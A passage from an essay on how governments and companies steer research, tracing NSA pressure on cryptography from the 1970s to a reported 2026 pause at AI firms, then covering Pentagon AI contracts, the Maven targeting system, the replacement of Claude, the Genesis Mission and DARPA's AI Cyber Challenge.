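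By 1969 many students and some professors wanted the military work to stop. On 4 March, researchers at MIT stopped their normal work for a day to discuss the misuse of science. Their main target was Charles Stark Draper's Instrumentation Laboratory, which had designed the guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and was working on guidance for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In April, Stanford students occupied a campus electronics laboratory for nine days to protest against its classified contracts and the military work at the university-owned Stanford Research Institute (SRI).

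Stanford ended classified research on campus and separated from SRI in 1970. MIT renamed Draper's laboratory after him and made it independent in 1973, but kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also did classified work. Most of the protesters had asked for something different. Many at Stanford had wanted the university to take closer control of SRI and change its research, and many at MIT had wanted Draper's engineers to move to civilian problems. Instead, SRI and the Draper laboratory went on working for the Pentagon, and the universities lost any say in their work.

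Separation still mattered on campus, because students could now expect to read what their professors wrote. However, Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* reports that George Gamota, a defence official, told a scientific meeting in 1980 that the Pentagon was repairing its ties with universities, which had weakened from the mid-1960s.

### The National Security Agency and academic cryptography

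Cryptography is the hardest subject to keep open, because code-breakers lose something when other people learn what they know. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, had the field almost to itself in America until the mid-1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of *public-key cryptography*, in which each user has a published key and a secret one. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the secret key can decrypt it. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a key. The next year, three researchers at MIT devised a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the factors of a very large number.

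In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, that papers at its next conference might break arms export law, which covered cryptography. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, still took legal advice. He presented two graduate students' papers himself at the conference, because a long court case could have harmed their careers more than his.

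The NSA also applied pressure by falsely telling the National Science Foundation that only the NSA had the authority to fund cryptography. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two inventions, including a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, but withdrew the orders after protests. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund part of a grant to Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA. He refused because he feared losing control over what he could publish.

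Justice Department lawyers had advised in 1978 that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing would violate the constitution, so the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to negotiation. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could object and ask for changes, but the author would make the final decision. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage the field.

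The damage is hard to see in the universities, where cryptography grew quickly during the 1980s, but voluntary review gave less protection to people who worked for companies. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented, wrote a paper at Xerox on new ciphers he had designed. The NSA objected, and Xerox agreed not to publish it. It came out only because someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

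IBM kept a more important secret for longer. In 1974 its engineers were designing what became the government's standard cipher when they discovered *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results to work out the key. IBM strengthened its cipher against this attack and, at the NSA's request, told nobody else. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir found the method independently and published it around 1990. It broke several other ciphers, including one from the Japanese telephone company NTT, whose designers had not known to defend against it. The secrecy probably helped American code-breakers, but it also left people using weak ciphers for some 15 years.

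In the 1990s the government tried to limit exports of strong encryption and to promote the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way into private communications. Fang recounts that engineers protested against both efforts, which eventually failed.

### The reported pause of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request was several weeks old, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it.

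VandeHei (2026) later reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. VandeHei could not tell whether all the companies had stopped, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had. They said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography at AI companies, and a first look at any significant finding (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

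In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say that their researchers, working independently, were testing unreleased models when they found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. The newer quantum-resistant standards are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027. The statement does not mention a pause.

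The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written the day before that governments should distinguish careful disclosure from slower research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies when people need time to fix a system. But she thinks cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument is standard among cryptographers.

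The NSA has a better reason for secrecy now than it had in 1977, when it was trying to stop other people from getting strong codes. Publishing a weakness in a code that banks already use would help thieves until the banks changed their systems. That is a good argument for delaying publication, which the companies have done anyway.

Stopping the research needs a further argument. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. But one of the sources in Geo News said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the lead in this field. The other source said the government might classify work by some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read it themselves.

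It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. A professor in 1981 could ignore the NSA's objections and publish, but an AI company may hope to sell to the government. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models, and occasionally delays them, more than the public knows. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

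A research agreement could have answered some of these questions before anyone found a weakness. It could specify how soon a company must report a discovery, how long the agency may delay a paper, and who settles disagreements. One starting point is a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, which states that the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them. But the directive doesn't cover research that a company pays for itself.

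### Company money and a joint agenda

AI companies also keep secrets when no spy agency has asked them to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its training, citing competition and safety.

In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise employee protests at Google and later became president of Signal, argues that company money now shapes AI research much as military money shaped science in the Cold War. She writes that the advances of the previous decade came less from new ideas than from large amounts of data and computing power, which a handful of companies control. Academics who want to work on the same kind of AI need the companies' computers, money or goodwill. Many will therefore choose questions the companies like, and those who criticise the companies put their careers at risk.

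*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) gives figures that support Whittaker on dependence. About 70% of new AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. These figures show where the people and computers are, but not which questions academics would otherwise have asked. Whittaker's argument has the same weakness as Forman's, because there is no AI research without patrons to use as a comparison. Her argument is stronger in one respect, because a physicist in 1955 could take a grant from the Navy, the Air Force or the Atomic Energy Commission and work in a university laboratory, whereas an academic today often can't examine a leading model without its owner's permission.

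More government money would not necessarily help. Whittaker criticises the NSCAI-supported plan for a national computing resource for researchers. She argues that if the government rented the computers from the big technology companies, academics would depend on those companies even more.

A joint agenda could correct the two influences or combine them, depending on the problem. Companies and the Pentagon both want more capable models, so an agenda for those would reinforce what companies already do. Their interests differ more over testing, because a company has little reason to pay for tests that might embarrass it, while a military that will depend on the system has good reason to want them. Neither has much reason to fund some questions, such as how military AI affects the civilians who live under it. Those need a separate funder, as the Galápagos expedition did.

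The two influences are more likely to combine in decisions about publication. A company can withhold a result to protect its business and an agency can withhold it for security, so either can block publication from a joint project. The seismologists avoided this because their sponsor needed other countries to believe the data. Research on testing AI systems could be similar, since a foreign government has little reason to accept an American claim that a model is safe if its own scientists can't repeat the test.

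## What the Pentagon buys from AI companies now

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the awards, presented them as a way to speed up the military's adoption of AI (CDAO, 2025). Its head, Doug Matty, talked about using "commercially available solutions" (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The agreements still resemble research contracts in some ways. The money came from the Pentagon's research and development budget, and the Department of Defense announced that Anthropic would develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities".

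### The 2025 prototype agreements

The $200 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million, or about 1% of it, when it signed with OpenAI in June 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). It committed the same amount to Anthropic in July. Both companies have fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreements, so the Pentagon pays agreed sums whatever the work costs.

By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended its agreement with OpenAI to June 2027 and raised its recorded value by only one dollar, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract records. HigherGov also lists a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to it in October 2025, more than the Pentagon had committed to the first agreement.

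These records may be incomplete. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many "other transaction" agreements it had or what they were worth, and congressional auditors found problems with the data again in 2025. If the OpenAI figure is roughly right, the Pentagon committed less under this agreement in nine months than DARPA spent each year on speech recognition in the early 1970s, even without adjusting for inflation.

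OpenAI's first tasks were mostly administrative. It planned to help the Pentagon "identify and prototype" uses for AI in health care for service members, managing data on weapons programmes and cyber defence. It said every use had to follow its own policies. Google was to supply AI chips and secure systems cut off from outside networks. Anthropic's plans came closest to research, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. They included work on reliability, resistance to attack and interpretability (finding out why a model gives the answers it does).

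OSRD's wartime contracts specified the problem and left the method open. The 2025 agreements do nearly the reverse, since they start with a model the company already sells, and the company and the military work out together what the military might use it for.

Much of what the public knows about the terms comes from more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out, that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026) describes them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a requirement that either a payroll assistant or a targeting tool could meet. All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, briefings and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through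 an imagined situation. The Pentagon blacked out the later deliverables.

Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will also place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands, to help the military use its system. OSRD's scientists kept in close contact with officers too, but they used what they learned to choose research problems.

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making nerve gas. The most disputed page, from one version of OpenAI's amended agreement with the Pentagon, asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI and the Pentagon call this version an early draft, and OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents,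 and none of those it received were labelled as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon, so the department clearly asked for such a model. It is unclear from the evidence whether OpenAI ever agreed. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

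The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to ask, since an analyst studying an enemy's chemical plant may need answers that a civilian model would refuse to give. But companies also use refusals to enforce their limits on use, so a line in a technical specification could undo a limit set elsewhere in the same contract.

The award notices for OpenAI and Anthropic leave open who owns a model after the company has adjusted it with military data. The two sides can negotiate this in an other transaction agreement. Pentagon guidance from August 2025 aims to secure the rights the department needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. A right to repair a frontier model is of little use unless the government also has the model's parameters and people who know how to retrain it. The company has strong commercial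 reasons not to share the parameters.

### Classified networks

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Anthropic's Claude there through its own software, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its AI, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies for AI work on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Among them are Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI, a fairly new company whose investors include a venture capital firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The Pentagon has published little about the terms of these agreements.

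The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year, about 0.6% of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion. It chose firms that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's digital and AI office, or that owned a large stake in a company that had. The total covers all the firms' work for the Pentagon, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI models. Still, it equals more than a quarter of the Pentagon's fiscal 2024 science and technology budget for all fields.

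### The Maven Smart System

Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, began with a problem the Pentagon chose itself. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have computers look through it first. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took over soon afterwards.

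This resembles directed research because the government stated a need and paid for years of work on it. But the result was a commercial product, which Palantir now licenses to the American military and its allies, according to Toh and Mullins.

The system puts information from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map. The version used by Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. The user can then compare the weapons within reach by flying time, distance and fuel before ordering a strike and watching the result. A language model, which was Claude until this year, answers questions in ordinary English and suggests what to do next.

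The gains in speed are large. In Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq War, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. The system also helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's war with Iran. These figures measure how fast people chose targets, not how often they chose wrongly. Toh and Ayoub write that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, and that the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians.

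Palantir's position has strengthened with each purchase. In May 2023 the Pentagon justified a $13 million contract without competition by naming Palantir the only suitable supplier, Poulson (2023) reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. Two years later, the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion. In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence that covers all Marines, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025).

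In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a *program of record*, a formally approved programme with dedicated money in the defence budget. Officials often have to find money for an experiment each year, whereas a program of record is part of the Pentagon's long-term plans. Congress still votes on the money. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

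The Pentagon has shown that it can provide steady money of this kind for a product that already works and has tens of thousands of users. Advocates of a research agenda want the same kind of funding for problems that nobody has solved.

### Replacing Claude

At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Anthropic's products in operations against Iran, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports. The Marines planned to do without Claude immediately, and a colonel confirmed that they would not use it in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

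On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after the deadline. The move therefore took at least seven months.

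Replacing Claude was slow partly because engineers had to remove it from each system separately, and every replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Scientific American adds that each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, so someone who has spent months learning when to distrust Claude has to start again with ChatGPT. Palantir says its software can work with any model, but that solves only the problem of connecting a new one.

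Seven months is quick for military procurement, but it would be a long time to go without a tool in wartime. The Pentagon avoided that gap by continuing to use Claude while it looked for replacements. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite the ban. The military would have less time to find a replacement if a supplier went bankrupt or cut off access.

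It is harder to tell whether the new models are as good. Michael says that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find xAI's Grok much faster, but he is responsible for the switch, so he has an interest in its success. Toh and Mullins think it is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Claude, but the press reports they cite about the difficulty of removing it date from March, when the work had barely begun.

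Michael also said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, since any company's model can fall behind. The dispute may also make companies more cautious. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Seventeen former officials then asked the court to reconsider because they believe the ruling threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026).

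### One need, two routes

To compare buying with research, suppose the Army wants an image-recognition model that flags uncertain classifications. Smoke, darkness or a damaged sensor can produce an image unlike any in the model's training data, and the model may still classify a bus as a missile launcher with high confidence.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 1,000 labels a confidence of 90%, about 900 of them should be correct. If only 600 are correct when there is smoke, the model makes four times as many mistakes as an officer who trusts it would expect.

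On the research route, a programme manager at DARPA might pay two universities and a company to spend four years finding out why a model's confidence becomes unreliable on poor images and how to correct the problem. Every team would take the same test each year, as DARPA's speech researchers did from the 1980s.

On the prototype route, the digital and AI office would publish the Army's need, and companies would pitch in short papers, slides and videos. The office might sign an agreement within months. The winning company would adapt a model it already had, and might be paid when at least 88% of the model's "90% certain" labels proved correct on 5,000 test images.

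| Question | Research programme | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The programme manager, who asks why confidence fails on poor images | The Army names a need, and the company proposes an answer |
| Effort or product? | Four years of work, with reports and yearly tests | A model that passes the agreed test |
| Who owns the result? | The universities and the company own their inventions, and the government has a licence | Negotiable, but the company would probably keep the model and license it |
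| Who may publish it or restrict its use? | The researchers publish their methods, and the Army can classify results from its own sensors | The company can keep its method secret, and its terms may limit how the Army uses the model |
| What happens on failure? | The government has paid the costs, and knows which methods did not work | Payments stop, and the company keeps most of what it learned |

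If the company left after the research programme, the Army would still have published methods, a good set of test images, a licence to any inventions and two university teams that understood the problem, but no software a soldier could use. If the company left after the prototype agreement, the Army would have its own images and test scores, and perhaps a copy of the model, which would become less accurate as sensors changed. A new supplier would have to start almost from the beginning.

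The Army could also bargain for a third party to keep a copy of the model and hand it over if the company withdrew, or pay the company to train government engineers. These terms would cost less if the Army negotiated them before it depended on the system.

The better route depends on whether anyone already knows how to solve the problem. If a company has a model that is nearly calibrated in smoke, four years of research would waste time and money. If nobody does, a company with a prototype agreement could adjust its model until it passed on the 5,000 test images, and the Army might not notice if the model was still overconfident in fog. Research on the general problem would at least help the Army write a harder test.

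The 2025 agreements allowed for such research, since Anthropic listed reliability among its aims. But according to HigherGov, the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to Anthropic's agreement by August 2025, and that money also had to pay for prototypes.

### Rules set by contract

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts it can handle surveillance or autonomous weapons well, according to the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). Lawfare has also published criticism of procurement as a way to govern military AI.

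The Intercept's documents support this view. The Pentagon blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements in September. A soldier who switches from ChatGPT to Grok may therefore work under different limits, and the public can't compare them.

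Company policies are also a fairly weak source of rules, since companies can change them. OpenAI's terms banned military use of its models until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025.

A research contract would have the same weakness, and officials can keep its terms secret too. Tillipman's criticism is a good reason to want legislation, but it gives the government little reason to prefer research contracts to purchases.

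### Speed and choice

The case for buying commercial software is strongest where the government has tried to build its own. Eight years ago the Defense Intelligence Agency began developing a data system called MARS to replace one from the Cold War, and it is still working on it. Palantir has filed a formal protest that accuses the agency of wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider commercial software, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Palantir wants the work, so its complaint that MARS gives unreliable results needs independent confirmation, but the project has taken a long time even if that complaint is wrong.

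Commercial models have arrived much faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to AI models for unclassified work. By the end of August 2026 staff could choose between Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). No research programme could have produced three competing models in under nine months. Michael's argument for variety is also sound, because the best model changes every few months and a government that builds its own would be stuck with it.

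The Pentagon needs more than access to a good model. One official told Vincent that a person could achieve as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, and blamed the portal, which could not run agents or work inside an email inbox. Michael's office could fix this without a new model, but it would need engineers who understand both the models and the military's networks.

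The Pentagon also has less choice than a list of eight suppliers suggests. It can now replace one language model with another, but officers who use those models to choose targets mostly reach them through Palantir's Maven Smart System. That system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates it now has about 80,000. If removing one model took seven months, replacing the system that connects the models to the military's data would probably take years.

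## Whether a government can still direct AI research

In the 1960s Licklider could change computing research by choosing which laboratories to fund. No official has that power over AI today, because companies have most of the money, computers and experts. A government that wants to set a research agenda has to find problems where a small funder can still make a difference, or offer companies something they can't easily buy.

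### A small share of the money

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined total is up to $740 billion. DARPA's fiscal 2026 budget was about $4.3 billion across all its fields, so the four companies would spend as much as DARPA's yearly budget about every two days. Civilian agencies requested roughly $3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, according to the federal office that coordinates computing research. Even the $32 billion a year that NSCAI wanted by 2026 would have been less than 5% of the companies' total.

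But capital spending is a poor measure of research. Most of it buys chips, buildings and electrical equipment, which the companies use largely to serve customers, and Amazon's figure includes warehouses, whereas DARPA mostly pays for people to work on problems. A fairer comparison is with the $65 billion that American businesses spent on AI research and development in 2023, which is still about 15 times DARPA's whole budget.

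National totals are also a poor guide to spending on any single problem. Suppose companies spend $30 million a year on finding out when a model's test results can be trusted. A government programme of the same size would double that spending, but the same money would make no noticeable difference to the training of larger models. Companies rarely publish what they spend on particular problems, so it is hard to tell where public money would matter.

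### How the Genesis Mission chose its problems

The American government's largest current attempt to set a research agenda is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The Energy Department leads it, using its 17 national laboratories. The mission's director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who used to run research at IBM.

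The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and microelectronics. The president's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and expand it with other agencies. The secretary must update the list every year. The energy department also had to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and try to demonstrate it on at least one challenge within 270 days. The order committed no money, as Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

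The Energy Department published 26 science and technology challenges in February 2026. A department committee drew up the list, and the Genesis Mission order gave companies no formal part in choosing it. One challenge was to use AI to plan and run the power grid, making decisions up to 100 times faster and improving the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10% (*Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). Others, such as unifying physics "from quarks to the cosmos", have no obvious end point.

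The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the challenges came largely from projects already under way at the national laboratories. This made a quick start easy, but it suggests that the department collected existing work as much as it chose new priorities. IFP wanted fewer than 26 challenges, because the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the mission, had one goal. It also expected cuts to be difficult, since laboratories would lose money and members of Congress would defend the laboratories in their own states.

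Gil has a sensible rule for choosing among problems. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* that he told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that AI suits a problem when a model keeps improving as it gets larger and is trained on more data. Teams that find such a pattern should get more computing and data. Gil accepted that some fields don't yet have the data this requires.

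Genesis is mainly a programme for using AI in science. Its 2026 call for proposals covered fusion, water supplies and nuclear waste, and only a few of its topics, such as AI for scientific reasoning, involved research on AI itself. Genesis's progress will therefore show whether a government can direct the use of AI in fields where it owns the laboratories, but it will show much less about whether a government can influence what frontier AI companies study.

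### Where the public money went

In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced more than $320 million for a cloud service to share scientific data and models, a consortium to build the models, 14 projects in robotics and automation, and 37 awards for preparing data and refining models (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for the model consortium, and four laboratories shared $40 million for the cloud service. Zhang noted that some of the competitions had opened in 2024, so the department had planned part of this work before the mission existed.

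A $293 million call for proposals followed in March 2026. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and larger ones for $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department of Energy selected 278 projects in July. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest was a three-year, $60 million effort to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run.

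In October the Department of Energy added 12 of the larger awards, worth $159 million in all (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). In one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer simulation of its experimental fusion device.

By July, over 15 federal agencies had made commitments totalling more than $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards, and the White House did not say how much of the total was new money.

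### What binds the companies

In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, signed memoranda of understanding with the Department of Energy. All had answered a request for information or already had related projects with the department, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

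The companies take on few obligations under these documents. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and a path towards possible later agreements. FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push* reports that Radical AI, a start-up with an automated laboratory, "went back and forth" with the department to adapt the wording to its own expertise. All 24 organisations signed eight weeks before the department published its challenges, so none can have promised to work on the final list.

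The companies' later pledges are more concrete. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, which it had set up to connect companies with its laboratories. The members offered computing, cloud services, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding. By November the total had reached $2.5 billion.

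The department's totals are based on what members reported. A company that pledges $10 million in credits probably counts them at the price it charges customers, which is more than the service costs to provide. Credits also tend to work only with the company's own products, so a laboratory that builds its methods around those products may have to pay for them later. The credits are still valuable because, according to Gil, the laboratories have far less computing than their scientists could use.

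Teams that receive public money have much firmer obligations. Under the milestone version of the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), officials pay only after they accept a piece of work, and they can end the project if the team misses a deadline. Each project must pass a review after six months to continue. Work must take place in the United States unless the department grants an exception, and some teams must share the cost. The department and the team choose between two sets of patent terms, and between open and proprietary terms for data.

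These agreements resemble OSRD's short, renewable wartime contracts. They bind the research teams, most of them led by universities and laboratories, but not the companies that have only signed a memorandum or donated credits. The South China Morning Post's description of Washington as a "mere tenant" is fair for some of the computing, since the department is building new machines in partnership with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle, but less so for the rest of the mission, because the government owns much of the data and the scientific instruments.

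### Results after one year

By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, and its list of challenges had grown to 33, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). A new supercomputer, Lux, had come online in less than a year. These mostly measure activity. The department chose its first teams only in July, so the nine-month projects should finish in spring 2027 at the earliest.

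It will be difficult to tell whether scientific productivity has doubled. Gil told Congress he would look at computing capacity, the quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems and how many scientists used them. A laboratory could improve on all four without making more discoveries. Some of the mission's other goals are easier to check, such as having quantum computers by 2028 that aren't prone to errors (Axios, *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

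Money is the more immediate problem. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion office of AI and quantum computing, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work. Congress had not agreed a budget by late November, nearly two months into the fiscal year. Gil calls the mission "a decade-long endeavor" and has said it needs a law with support from both parties, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). It now rests on an executive order, which the next president could cancel.

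Some people also worry that Genesis displaces other research. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Scientists doubt that the department's reduced advisory committee has the expertise to plan for the physical sciences as a whole (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise*). It would be a mistake to fund Genesis by cutting the kind of small grants that kept neural network research going. IFP, which supports the mission, gives similar advice.

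### DARPA's contest to repair software

DARPA chose a much narrower problem for its AI Cyber Challenge, announced in August 2023. Hospitals, banks and water companies depend on open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, and attackers search it for flaws to exploit. DARPA asked teams to build systems that would find and fix these flaws without human help.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge awarded $29.5 million. Seven small businesses received $1 million each so they could afford to take part, seven finalists received $2 million each, and the top three teams shared $8.5 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided technical advice and access to their models.

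DARPA ran a competition in which AI systems had to find mistakes planted in real programs and repair them without breaking the programs. In the semi-final in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the planted mistakes and repaired 25%. In the final a year later, they found 54 of 70 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

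Commercial language models improved a great deal between the two rounds, so DARPA can't take all the credit for the better scores. DARPA chose the problem, set a clear test and required finalists to release their systems as open source. A company might well have built a similar product for banks, but would have had little reason to give one to volunteers who couldn't pay. DARPA spent $29.5 million, far less than the models had cost, and directed some of their benefit to people companies would probably have neglected.

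DARPA's AI Quantified programme, announced in 2024, funds research on whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do. A model might read 95% of test X-rays correctly and then fail on images from a new type of scanner. Its researchers are looking for conditions under which success on some problems guarantees success on a wider class, and for ways to recognise when it doesn't.

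The research may fail, because nobody has a theory that predicts the behaviour of today's large models well enough to guarantee it. It is still a good choice for a public funder, because companies can sell models without such a guarantee and every buyer would benefit if someone found one.

### Britain and China

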